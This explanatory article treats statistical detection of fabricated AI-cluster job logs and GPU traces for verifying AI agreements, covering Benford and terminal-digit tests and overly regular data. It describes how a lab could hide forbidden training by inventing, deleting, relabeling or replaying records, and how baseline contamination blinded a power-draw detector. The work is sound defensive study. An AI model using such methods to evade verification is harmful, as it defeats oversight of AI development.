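# Statistical Detection of Fabricated Compute and Job Logs

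## What would an inspector be testing, and what counts as fabrication?

Statistical detection of fabricated compute logs means using statistical tests to judge whether the records of a computing cluster's activity describe real events or were made up. A cluster is a large group of networked machines that share work. The big AI companies' clusters contain many thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Software on the cluster records which jobs used the chips, for how long and how hard, and companies use these logs for planning and repair. Researchers have also begun to ask how governments could check that a company, or a rival country, keeps to limits on AI development. The logs might serve as evidence, but the party that hands them over might have a reason to falsify them.

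Suppose an agreement forbids a lab to do research on new training methods but lets it go on serving its existing models to customers. An inspector asks for six months of cluster records. One line among several hundred thousand might look like this (the values are made up):

| Field | Value | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | 481207 | the scheduler, counting upward |
| User | rlin | the account that submitted the job |
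| Job name | eval_sweep_7 | the user's own wording |
| Chips requested | 64 | the user's choice |
| Time limit | 12:00:00 | the user's choice, or the cluster's default |
| Submitted | 2026-03-11 14:02:37 | the scheduler's clock |
| Started | 2026-03-11 14:19:05 | the scheduler's clock |
| Ended | 2026-03-12 02:19:36 | the scheduler's clock |
| Outcome | stopped at time limit | the scheduler |

The scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines, writes the whole line, including the values that people chose. On scientific clusters the scheduler is usually Slurm, which *Data Version Management and Machine-Actionable Reproducibility for HPC* (2025) calls the dominant scheduler worldwide. The job above waited a little over 16 minutes for its chips, then ran until the scheduler stopped it half a minute past its limit, using about 769 chip-hours. The 64 chips and the twelve-hour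 limit are convenient numbers because people chose them, but nobody chose the seconds in the timestamps.

Genuine log entries can look fabricated if an inspector misreads them. A Slurm record from the University of Cape Town describes a job that had been running for seven minutes but already has an end time, exactly one hour after the start. That end time is the start time plus the job's one-hour limit. An inspector who mistook such entries for finished jobs would find suspiciously exact durations.

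The lab also hands over utilization traces, series of readings from each chip. Here are five minutes from one of the 64, again made up:

| Time | Busy (%) | Memory in use (GB) | Power draw (W) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:19 | 0 | 0.6 | 74 | 31 |
| 14:20 | 4 | 41.2 | 131 | 33 |
| 14:21 | 97 | 71.8 | 655 | 52 |
| 14:22 | 98 | 71.8 | 661 | 58 |
| 14:23 | 38 | 71.8 | 317 | 53 |

The chip sits idle, loads a model into memory, computes at full load and then slows down, perhaps while the job saves its results. On NVIDIA chips, a monitoring program can collect readings of this activity through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the main weakness of this channel as the operator's control over the software that reads the counters.

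Job records and traces come from different programs, but an analyst can line them up. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults on clusters, works out which job each machine was running in every minute and splits the machine's readings at the job boundaries recorded in Slurm. An inspector could do the same with job 481207 and expect 64 traces to become active shortly after 14:19:05.

### Who would rely on such records

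Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do. A verifier would check the registry, and the data center would then show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out this idea of compute accounting in more detail. In one version the verifier counts the hours for which chips were active, using electricity meters or similar sensors, and compares the count with the hours that the declared work should have needed:

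chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization here is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful calculation. If a lab declares 10^24 operations on chips that can each perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, the declared work accounts for about 694,000 chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. If the meters show a million, about 306,000 are unexplained. At 28 percent utilization, however, the same work would have taken 992,000 chip-hours, leaving only about 8,000 unexplained. Baker and colleagues put the real range at below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on workload, hardware and software. They propose that the verifier assume a high figure, so that a lab cannot pass off hidden work as inefficiency, but they acknowledge that honest, inefficient labs could then set off false alarms. The lab's log is part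 of what the lab declares, so it is a claim to be checked against the meters.

Two proposals from 2026 rely more directly on the records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists "recordkeeping and disclosure on request" among 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody carries out forbidden research. High-risk organizations would keep an auditable record of their activities, including compute workloads, and submit selected parts when inspectors ask. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since it requires states to declare relevant activities and open facility records during inspections. Scher considers recordkeeping easier to introduce than full-time auditors inside the lab, and probably more acceptable, but rates it as weaker evidence.

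AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary, proposes a bolder scheme called "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to work logs, code, internal messages and compute telemetry. The commentary notes that companies already save logs of the jobs their staff submit, and concludes that a slowdown need not wait for new technology. This argument is largely persuasive about access but less so about authenticity, since the inspectors would be using "monitoring systems the companies already operate". Live access does make falsification harder than a handover of files, because a lab would have to produce false records as events unfolded, and inspectors could question in person whoever was named on a job. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think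 tank, recommends building better tools in the meantime, including hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data center. Until those exist, an inspector may have little besides the lab's own files.

### Four ways to falsify a log

Security researchers have long counted log tampering by attackers among the threats to computing clusters. *Defining a Comprehensive Threat Model for High Performance Computational Clusters*, for example, describes an attacker who alters users' quotas of computing time. In an inspection, the suspect is instead the operator, who has rightful control of every program that writes the log.

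If the lab ran a forbidden experiment on 64 chips through the night of March 11, it could invent an innocent job for that night, with matching traces. This is fabrication in the strict sense, which means making up records of events that did not happen. A person or a program chose every value in these records, down to the seconds, so tests for odd digits or unnatural regularity have the most invented data to examine.

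The lab could also delete the line and hand over the rest. Each remaining record would then be genuine, so a test of the individual values will usually flag the log about as often as it flags an honest one. An inspector would have to look for gaps and inconsistencies, such as a skipped job number, 64 chips at full power with no job assigned to them, or a total of chip-hours lower than the meter readings indicate. Baker and colleagues treat deletion as a separate problem even for chips that sign cryptographic certificates of their work. A signature shows that a certificate is authentic, but assurance that the operator has not thrown a certificate away or avoided making one also requires secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software.

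Relabeling keeps the genuine record but changes the job's description, so that a forbidden training run is logged as "eval_sweep_7". The times, chip count and traces are all true. The original description may also have been uninformative. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), a study of activity on scientific clusters, reports that job logs more often than not record only the application's name, which may be as unhelpful as "a.out". To expose a false label, an inspector has to compare it with the chips' physical behavior, such as their power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that power draw was enough to identify at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in simulation.

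In a replay, the lab presents a genuine recording from one period as if it came from another. For example, it might relabel traces from a quiet night in January as traces from March 11. The recording keeps all its internal patterns, including those that no forger would have thought to imitate. But it doesn't match the other logs from March 11 or the temperature of the machine room that night, and it duplicates the January original, which the inspector may also hold.

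A lab hiding a forbidden job would probably need more than one kind of fabrication. Deleting the job's record would leave its 64 busy chips unexplained, so the lab would also have to invent a record or replay a trace to account for them. Genuine logs also have gaps and wrong values, so a defect alone does not show that anyone lied.

### How a statistical test works

A teacher tells a student to toss a coin 100 times and write down the results, then suspects that the student made them up. The teacher counts how often the list switches between heads and tails. People who invent such lists tend to switch too often, because long runs do not look random to them.

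One hundred tosses contain 99 neighboring pairs, and with a fair coin each pair has a 1/2 probability of being a switch. Honest lists therefore average 49.5 switches, with a standard deviation of about 5. This spread of honest values is the reference distribution. Suppose the student's list has 62 switches. The p-value is the probability that an honest list gives a result at least as extreme, here 62 or more switches, which is about 0.8 percent. It is not the probability that the student is honest, which also depends on how common cheating is.

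The teacher should choose a rule before looking at the list, such as flagging any list with 60 or more switches. About 2 percent of honest lists have that many, which is the rule's false-alarm rate. The rule's power is the probability that it flags an invented list, and calculating it requires an assumption about how people invent lists. If the student switches 60 percent of the time, the power is only 49 percent, but it rises to 98 percent with 400 tosses and the same false-alarm rate. If the student has learned to switch half the time, the power drops to the false-alarm rate regardless of the number of tosses.

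The likelihood ratio compares the two explanations. For 62 switches and 37 non-switches, it is (0.6/0.5)^62 × (0.4/0.5)^37, or about 21. This means the result is about 21 times more probable if the student invented the list in the way described than if the coin produced it. A list with 50 switches has a ratio of about 0.16, which counts in the student's favor.

A six-month cluster log has far more than 400 entries, so a test could have very high power against a crude forgery. The difficulty is the reference distribution, which can be calculated for a coin but has to be measured for a cluster, using records already known to be genuine. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how much depends on that step. Kimpson fitted a model to the current that one GPU drew during permitted work, and set the threshold so that 5 percent of a separate batch of honest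 five-second readings exceeded it. On a separate test day, the model flagged under 1 percent of honest readings and at least 99.9 percent of readings from hidden training. When Kimpson mixed 18 readings of training into the 340 that set the threshold, detection of one form of hidden training fell to zero, and no alarms on honest work revealed the problem. An inspector who uses the lab's own earlier logs as the standard of normality runs the same risk.

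### Has anyone tried it on cluster logs?

As of early December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published a trial in which they mixed forged job records from an AI cluster with genuine ones, applied statistical tests and counted the errors, so nobody can cite a measured power for such a test.

Some related work is less relevant to detecting fabricated logs than it sounds. The *TRACE artifact*, code and data from a study of what data-center telemetry lets an auditor detect about large training runs, includes 20,284 synthetic cases. According to its documentation, the expected answers restate the same constants that the program tests against, so a match measures internal consistency, not detection. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains a classifier on real and synthetic log traces, then estimates the probability that the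 classifier ranks a random real trace above a random synthetic one, where 0.5 is chance. This measure would suit a forgery trial, but the paper's purpose is to generate realistic logs, so it counts a value closer to 0.5 as better.

The closest thing to a trial used small neural networks. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained three types of network, none with much more than half a million parameters, and recorded 15 or 16 statistics at every step, such as the current error and the size of the update. They fabricated runs by stopping training early and filling the rest of the record with a slightly noisy copy of genuine statistics, which is a form of replay. Three anomaly detectors scored the runs. The probability that a detector rated a random fabricated run as more anomalous than a random honest one was at most 0.56, hardly better than guessing. One of the detectors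 did much better on runs with corrupted training data, rating them as more anomalous than honest runs with probability 0.98 on one type of network and 1.00 on another.

Recomputation worked much better. The verifier drew random segments of the run, restarted each from a saved state and checked whether it led to the reported result. If a share s of the run is fake and the verifier draws k segments, the chance that the fabrication goes undetected is at most (1 − s)^k. With ten segments, this limit is 35 percent when a tenth of the run is fake and 0.1 percent when half is. In the experiment, the verifier caught every half-fake run but missed between 31 and 49 percent of the runs that were one-tenth fake, depending on the network. The high figure came mostly from draws that missed the fake part by chance.

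This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to catch replay by statistics alone. The forger in the experiment worked from a genuine record of the same process, which is ideal material, and any lab with an archive has such records too. But Nguyen and colleagues tried only one method of forgery, and the statistics they tested did not have to match any other records. The entries in a job log must be consistent with one another about which chips were free, and also with the traces and electricity meter readings. Nobody has measured how often a forger would fail to keep them consistent.

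Without a direct trial, an answer has to draw on two other bodies of work. Forensic statisticians have applied digit and regularity tests to account books and scientific data, including cases where the truth later became known. Computer scientists have published studies of real cluster logs, which give some idea of what a genuine record looks like.

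## How do digit-frequency tests work?

Digit-frequency tests compare how often each digit occurs in a set of records with how often it should occur in genuine ones. The best known test uses Benford's law, under which the first digit is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d). Leading zeros do not count, so 0.047 and 4,700 both begin with 4. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881 because the first pages of logarithm tables wore out much faster than the last, evidently because people looked up numbers beginning with 1 more often than numbers beginning with 9. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it and in 1938 supported it with more than 20,000 values from twenty tables, including river areas and baseball statistics.

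Hill's *A Statistical Derivation of the Significant-Digit Law* (1996) reports that the statisticians Diaconis and Freedman found convincing evidence that Benford had adjusted rounding errors to make his data fit the law better. Hill's *The Difficulty of Faking Data* gives an example from a table of 335 values, where the share beginning with 7 is listed as 5.5 percent. No whole number of values gives that share, since 18 out of 335 is 5.4 percent and 19 is 5.7 percent. The unadjusted data also fit the law well.

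### Where the probabilities come from

The law holds when values lie evenly along a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. On such a scale, 1 is as far from 2 as 4 is from 8. A value between 1 and 10 has a base-10 logarithm between 0 and 1. It begins with 3 if it is at least 3 and less than 4, which means that its logarithm lies between 0.477 and 0.602. That slice takes up 12.5 percent of the scale, so evenly scattered logarithms land in it 12.5 percent of the time. For any digit d, the width of the slice is

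log10(d + 1) − log10(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | Slice of the logarithmic scale | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.301 | 30.1% |
| 2 | 0.301 to 0.477 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 0.477 to 0.602 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.602 to 0.699 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.699 to 0.778 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 0.778 to 0.845 | 6.7% |
| 7 | 0.845 to 0.903 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 0.903 to 0.954 | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.954 to 1 | 4.6% |

Multiplying a value by 10 adds exactly 1 to its logarithm without changing its digits, so the same nine slices repeat between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. For example, a duration of 3,520 seconds has the logarithm 3.547, and the fractional part, 0.547, falls in the slice for 3. Berger and Hill (2019) state in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* that values follow the law if and only if the fractional parts of their logarithms are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

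A change of units multiplies every value by the same number, which shifts every logarithm by the same distance. Evenly scattered logarithms stay evenly scattered, so durations that follow the law in seconds also follow it in hours. Hill proved that no other distribution of digits has this property. For example, doubling turns every number that begins with 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 into one that begins with 1, and the probabilities of those five digits add up to 30.1 percent, which is the probability of a leading 1. Because of this property, genuine figures that someone has multiplied by a constant will pass the test as easily as the originals.

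### Why some data follow the law and others do not

Few single processes follow Benford's law exactly. Berger and Hill list the normal, uniform and exponential distributions among those that never do. Some heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few very large values hold much of the total, can come arbitrarily close. Most of Benford's individual tables were also imperfect fits, and the best fit came from pooling them.

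Hill's theorem explains why pooling helps. When values come from many randomly chosen distributions, and the choice of distributions favors no unit of measurement on average, the digits of the pooled values converge to Benford's law, even if none of the distributions follows it. One source may have too many 2s and another too many 7s, but these biases cancel over many sources.

The proviso matters because a biased mixture can violate the law. Hill's example of a biased mixture is the volumes of products from randomly chosen European drinks companies. These are probably convenient numbers of liters, so converting them to gallons would change the digits radically. The volumes of mammal species are not tied to the liter in this way. Berger and Hill describe a mixture that does not follow the law at all, in which half of the values lie between 2 and 3 and the rest between 4 and 5, so none begins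 with 1. Hill concedes that nobody can prove the proviso, or independence, for real data, but considers the proviso a reasonable assumption in many cases. An assumption is too weak a basis for an accusation, so an analyst should first confirm that genuine records of the same kind follow the law.

The usual advice is to look for values that span several powers of ten. This is a useful rule of thumb, since narrow ranges cause most of the obvious failures of Benford's law. For example, the heights of adults in centimeters nearly all begin with 1. Slepkov, Ironside and DiBattista (2013), in *Benford's Law*, include the advice among their guidelines, but Berger and Hill count it as a common error. A wide spread is neither necessary nor sufficient for values to follow the law. Values that all lie between 1 and 10 can follow it exactly. In a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation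 1, hardly any values begin with 1, and multiplying them all by 100 makes the spread a hundred times larger without changing any first digits.

Numbers that people or programs assign also do not follow Benford's law. Phone numbers in one region share their opening digits. The job numbers that a scheduler assigns are counters, and the share of a counter's values that begin with 1 depends on where the count stops. One in nine of the numbers from 1 to 999 begins with 1, but more than half of those from 1 to 1,999 do.

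A cap on recorded values also distorts the digits. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) tested data from studies of animal behavior, such as the time a fish takes to leave a refuge. Researchers often stop the clock after a set period and record the maximum for any animal that has not emerged. These entries repeat the same number, so Eckhartt and Ruxton removed them before testing. Job durations that end at a time limit pose the same problem.

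Rounding has a similar effect. *Severe Testing of Benford's Law* (Cerqueti and Lupi, 2022) examined 967,152 expenses of the state of Oklahoma. The first digits came close to Benford's law, but the first two digits clustered at 10, 15, 20, 25 and other round values. This clustering is not evidence of fraud, since people often spend round sums.

### Second digits and terminal digits

A number has the second digit d if it begins with 1d, 2d and so on up to 9d. Adding the nine slices gives the probability:

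P(second digit = d) = log10(1 + 1/(10 + d)) + log10(1 + 1/(20 + d)) + … + log10(1 + 1/(90 + d))

| Digit | Second position | Third position | Fourth position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.97% | 10.18% | 10.02% |
| 1 | 11.39% | 10.14% | 10.01% |
| 2 | 10.88% | 10.10% | 10.01% |
| 3 | 10.43% | 10.06% | 10.01% |
| 4 | 10.03% | 10.02% | 10.00% |
| 5 | 9.67% | 9.98% | 10.00% |
| 6 | 9.34% | 9.94% | 9.99% |
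| 7 | 9.04% | 9.90% | 9.99% |
| 8 | 8.76% | 9.86% | 9.99% |
| 9 | 8.50% | 9.83% | 9.98% |

The percentages level out because the slices of the logarithmic scale become narrow. The slice from 1 to 2 is more than six times as wide as the slice from 9 to 10, but the slice from 351 to 352 is only 0.3 percent wider than the slice from 352 to 353.

Terminal digits, the last ones recorded, tend to be uniformly distributed even in data that do not follow Benford's law. Almost any smooth distribution is nearly flat over ten neighboring values, so each terminal digit gets about a tenth of the cases. Dlugosz and Müller-Funk (2009), in *The value of the last digit*, proved this approximation for continuous distributions. The approximation requires numbers with enough digits. If two-digit numbers follow Benford's law, for example, 12.0 percent end in 0 and only 8.5 percent in 9, because the terminal digit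 is also the second digit.

The US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded health research, has used terminal digits in its cases. Its *Statistical Forensics* explains the idea with a radioactivity count of 5179. A repeat of the measurement might give 5118 or 5134, so the last two digits are noise, and a forger who is careful about the size of the number may give them little thought. In one case, a researcher's notebook mixed genuine counts, confirmed by the counter's printed tapes, with counts for samples that could not have been measured because they had never left the experimental sheet. Only the invented counts had terminal digits that departed significantly from uniform. In another case, one column of a published table failed the test, and the notebooks contained no data for that column. The columns that the notebooks supported passed.

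Walter and Richards, in *Legal Defenses to the Use of Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, point out that the method assumes that the digits tested carry no information about the measurement and that a fabricator will not choose them randomly. Comparing genuine and suspect counts from the same notebook partly tests the first assumption. If the instrument or the researcher's rounding habits had produced the uneven digits, the genuine counts should show them too.

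### Measuring the departure

Suppose that 25.0 percent of 1,000 values begin with 1, against the 30.1 percent expected under Benford's law. The z-score expresses the difference in standard deviations. For an observed share p, an expected share b and n values,

z = (p − b) ÷ √(b(1 − b)/n)

With 1,000 values, the standard deviation is 1.45 percentage points and z is about −3.5. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 0.04 percent of the time. With 100 values, the standard deviation grows to 4.6 points and z shrinks to −1.1, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 27 percent of the time. Computing nine z-scores and reporting the most extreme makes a false alarm more likely, so the threshold should be stricter. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by nine, and the result for 1,000 values would still be significant.

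Pearson's chi-square test checks all the digits at once. For each digit, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected shares and divides by the expected share. The analyst then adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the number of values tested. With nine possible first digits, this statistic exceeds 15.5 only 5 percent of the time for genuine data that follow Benford's law.

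The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average absolute difference between the observed and expected shares. Mark Nigrini, an accounting researcher who popularized Benford tests among auditors, set thresholds for it from experience. As Slepkov and colleagues list them, a first-digit MAD of up to 0.006 counts as close conformity, up to 0.012 as acceptable, up to 0.015 as marginal, and anything higher as nonconforming.

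Eckhartt and Ruxton recommend a less common test for general screening, based on the average first digit. First digits should average 3.44, with a variance of 6.06. The analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected averages, multiplies it by the number of values and divides by the variance. For genuine data, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. In simulations with up to 1,000 values, this test detected the simulated departures from expected digit frequencies more often than Pearson's chi-square test did.

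To compare the measures, suppose the 5.1 points missing from digit 1 are split equally among the other eight digits. If the shares stay fixed as the number of values grows, the results are as follows.

| | 100 values | 1,000 values | 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score for digit 1 | −1.1 | −3.5 | −11.1 |
| Pearson's chi-square (limit 15.5) | 1.3 | 13.1 | 131 |
| Test of the average digit (limit 3.84) | 0.9 | 8.7 | 87 |
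| MAD | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Average MAD of data that follow the law | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

With 1,000 values, Pearson's test misses the departure, but the recommended test of the average digit detects it. Pearson's test has less power against any particular pattern of error because it allows for every possible pattern. However, the test of the average digit misses errors that leave the average unchanged, such as extra 2s and extra 8s that offset each other. Eckhartt and Ruxton would therefore keep Pearson's test and a graph of the digits as supplements.

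They also recommend doing more than the usual practice of running one test on first digits and reporting the p-value. An analyst should decide beforehand whether the data ought to follow Benford's law, have at least about 200 values, test second digits as well as first, and run the same tests on comparable data that nobody suspects. Ideally, the analyst should not know which dataset is suspected.

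Eckhartt and Ruxton tried digit-frequency tests on five datasets about animal behavior, two of them from papers that a journal had retracted because of irregular data. The test of the average digit flagged both retracted datasets, on first and second digits, and none of the other three. On first digits, Pearson's test flagged both retracted datasets and one of the others. A one-sided version of the average-digit test, which detects only averages that are too high, missed both retracted datasets on first digits. It is based on the assumption that a naive forger uses large first digits too often, but the average in the retracted data was too low. Five datasets are far too few to estimate an error rate. The retracted data also contained unexplained duplicates, which a direct search for repeated values might have found sooner.

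### Too few values and too many

The last two rows of the table show that Nigrini's thresholds don't account for sample size. Cerqueti and Lupi proved that the average MAD of data that follow the law is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values. For first digits it is about 0.235/√n. With 100 values the average is 0.023, so a typical genuine sample would be classed as nonconforming. With a million values it is 0.0002, and data could depart from the law by dozens of times the chance level and still be classed as closely conforming. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) still uses the threshold for close conformity, although it also cites newer critical values.

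Nigrini preferred the MAD because the standard tests have the opposite problem, becoming too sensitive as the number of records grows. If 30.0 percent of the values begin with 1 when Benford's law predicts 30.1, z is about −0.07 with a thousand values, −2.2 with a million and −4.4 with four million. No real process follows the law exactly, so every genuine dataset fails if it has enough records.

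Cerqueti and Lupi illustrate this with six datasets that another researcher had called excellent examples of Benford's law. Pearson's test rejected all six on first digits at the 5 percent level. One dataset contained 19,451 intervals between earthquakes, which presumably nobody fabricated. Its chi-square was 53, a value that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 samples, yet its MAD was 0.0048, within the range for close conformity.

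Cerqueti and Lupi estimate how large a departure the data support, rather than only testing whether there is one. They subtract the MAD that chance alone would produce, then calculate the largest excess that the evidence strongly supports. For first digits, they treat an excess of about 0.01 as substantial, based on Nigrini's thresholds, and none of the six datasets reached it. For the first two digits together, only the Oklahoma expenses showed a substantial excess. Nigrini's scale rated those same digits marginally acceptable, which Cerqueti and Lupi call "totally misleading". In *How much is too much?*, Cano-Rodríguez (2025) also objects that the usual measures depend on sample size and are hard to interpret, and proposes a common scale for them, the equivalent contamination proportion. With either approach, someone still has to judge how much departure matters.

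A large sample is still necessary when only some of the records are false. Suppose a tenth of the values in a file are invented, 25.0 percent of those begin with 1, and the rest of the file follows Benford's law. Then 29.6 percent of all the values begin with 1. The gap from the expected 30.1 percent is a tenth of what it would be if every value were invented, so the analyst needs 100,000 values instead of 1,000 to get the same z-score of −3.5. In a sample that large, small departures from the law in the genuine records may affect the result as much as the false records do. Testing subsets, such as one user's jobs or one week, could concentrate the false records, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

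### How well people invent digits

Digit tests can catch fabrication only if the invented digits fail to match the patterns in real data. People who fake coin tosses make this kind of mistake by including too few long runs. In *The Difficulty of Faking Data*, Hill describes separating nearly all of students' real lists of 200 tosses from their fakes by looking for a run of six heads or six tails, which appears in about 97 percent of real lists but rarely in fake ones. People also tend to avoid repetition when they make up digits. Hill cites a 1953 experiment by the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, whose subjects avoided triplets such as 222 and favored ones such as 653, whose digits all differ.

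Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data Fabrication*, asked people to invent three-digit lottery numbers with digits as random as they could make them. Many failed to make the digits random. Across 8,280 digits, the order from most to least frequent was 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8, 5. The subjects did best in the leftmost place, but success in one place did not predict success in another. Since they were trying to be random, the experiment suggests that knowing about the test is not enough to pass it when inventing digits by hand.

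The order also helps to distinguish invention from rounding. Rounding produces too many 0s and 5s, as in the Oklahoma expenses, but these subjects chose 5 least often, and 0 was also among their least common choices. An excess of 0s and 5s in a log is therefore more likely to come from rounding than from invented random digits. A shortage of 0s and 5s is weaker evidence of invention, because the subjects' preferences did not correlate strongly with one another, so there is no standard human pattern to look for.

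First digits are a poor indicator of fabrication. In *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, Diekmann (2004) asked students at the University of Bern to fabricate regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity varies with another. The figures had to look plausible and support the claim that higher unemployment benefits prolong unemployment. In two experiments, with 100 and 130 invented coefficients, the first digits declined in frequency from 1 to 9 much as Benford's law predicts. A chi-square test did not reject the first digits in either experiment, but the second digits clearly failed in both.

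A third experiment collected up to 100 four-digit coefficients from each of 14 students, enough to test each student separately. At the 5 percent level, tests of the first digit detected 3 students, tests of the second digit 10, the third 12 and the fourth 13. Diekmann calls the plausible first digits surprising in the abstract of the version published in 2007. One explanation is that people who know roughly how large their numbers should be get the first digit nearly right, but have nothing to guide them on the later digits.

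These counts need some caution because several students wrote fewer than 50 coefficients. That leaves fewer than five expected cases per digit, which makes the chi-square approximation rough. But the pattern recurs across all three experiments, and a check on genuine data supports it. Diekmann collected 1,457 coefficients from a leading sociology journal. Their second digits fitted the law, but their first digits did not, mainly because 10.1 percent began with 5 and the law predicts 7.9 percent. The first-digit test therefore rejected the published coefficients, although it had passed most of the forged ones.

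People can also invent plausible numbers by calculating them. Slepkov and colleagues examined 5,671 wrong answers from a bank of multiple-choice physics questions. Question writers had made up all of these answers to mislead students, yet the first digits had a MAD of 0.0054, which counts as close conformity to Benford's law. The writers may have derived the wrong answers from the right ones or from typical mistakes, and arithmetic on realistic quantities tends to preserve conformity to Benford's law or even produce it.

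In *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, Diekmann and Jann (2010) strongly doubt that the law can distinguish manipulated from genuine statistical estimates, because a valid test must produce few false alarms and few misses. This objection applies most strongly to first-digit tests. Terminal-digit tests are better founded, because the uniformity of terminal digits does not depend on Benford's law and is hard for people to imitate. But the experiments on imitation used numbers that people wrote by hand. A lab inventing thousands of job records would probably use a program, whose output might not show the same patterns.

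## How can data be too smooth or too regular to be real?

Genuine data vary by chance, and an analyst can often calculate by how much. Invented data tend to vary less. Suppose ten students each toss a coin 100 times and all ten report between 49 and 51 heads. A fair coin gives a result in that range about 24 percent of the time, so no single report is suspicious. But the probability that ten honest students would all get such a result is about one in two million.

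Simonsohn (2012) points out that a successful forger has to know both what the measurements usually look like and how much they should vary by chance. His *Just post it* describes two psychologists caught by this kind of reasoning. People who invent numbers by hand usually get the chance variation wrong. A random number generator can produce as much variation as its user wants, but the user still has to choose the distribution. Real data contain clumps, such as those at the round numbers people prefer, that a simple generator does not produce. *The Difficulty of Faking Data* gives the general rule that a good test checks for a property that genuine data of a given type very probably have and fabricated data very probably lack.

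### Results that fit a theory too well

The longest dispute about overly good data concerns Gregor Mendel, the friar who published the basic laws of heredity in 1866 after studying about 29,000 pea plants. His theory predicts that certain crosses give three round seeds for every wrinkled one. Mendel counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled seeds, which is 19 seeds from an exact 3:1 ratio. The standard deviation for a count of that size is 37 seeds, so a result this close is not unusual.

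In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1936) examined all of Mendel's experiments together. He used Pearson's chi-square, as analysts do for digits, but looked for a value that was too small instead of too large. A large chi-square means that the data fit the theory badly. If the theory is right and the counts are honest, chi-square should on average equal its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons that the data allow. Mendel's data have 84 degrees of freedom but a chi-square of only 41.6. With a standard deviation of 13, that is more than three standard deviations below the expected value.

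Fisher put the probability of a fit as close as Mendel's at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got 2 in 100,000.

| Experiments | Expected chi-square | Mendel's chi-square | Probability of a fit at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratio | 7 | 2.1 | 4.8% |
| One trait, 2:1 ratio | 8 | 5.2 | 26% |
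| Two traits together | 8 | 2.8 | 5.4% |
| Makeup of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.13% |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.3 | 4.9% |
| Examples of single plants | 20 | 12.5 | 10% |
| All | 84 | 41.6 | 0.002% |

Only the work on egg and pollen cells looks very odd by itself. The other experiments each fit somewhat better than average, as any honest experiment might, but none fits worse.

Fisher also noticed that some of Mendel's counts fit a prediction that was wrong. To tell pure plants from hybrids that looked the same, Mendel grew ten offspring of each plant and classed it as pure if all ten showed the dominant form. A hybrid passes this test by chance 5.6 percent of the time (0.75^10 = 0.056). Mendel expected 400 hybrids among 600 plants and reported 399, but with these misclassifications he should have counted only about 377.5. His experiment with three traits had the same flaw,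 and its counts also fit the wrong prediction. Fisher calculated that chance would move the counts in both experiments this far toward Mendel's predictions once in 444 trials. Someone adjusting the counts to fit those predictions could easily produce the same result. Fisher thought it possible that Mendel "was deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected".

At least 50 papers on the controversy appeared between 1964 and 2007, and most replies to Fisher defended Mendel. Pires and Branco accept Fisher's arithmetic but propose an innocent cause. Suppose that Mendel repeated any experiment whose p-value fell below some level α, and reported only the better of the two results. A p-value from an honest experiment is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a reported p-value to be below some x smaller than α, however, both attempts must have come out below x, so

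P(reported p-value ≤ x) = x² for x ≤ α, and (1 + α)x − α for x > α

The model fits the data best when α is about 0.2, which means that Mendel repeated the worst fifth of his experiments. At that value, 1 percent of reported p-values fall below 0.1 instead of 10 percent, and about a third of simulations produce a total chi-square as low as Mendel's. Mendel mentions several further experiments without giving figures, but he reports both results of the one repetition he describes in detail, a count of 60:40 followed by one of 65:35.

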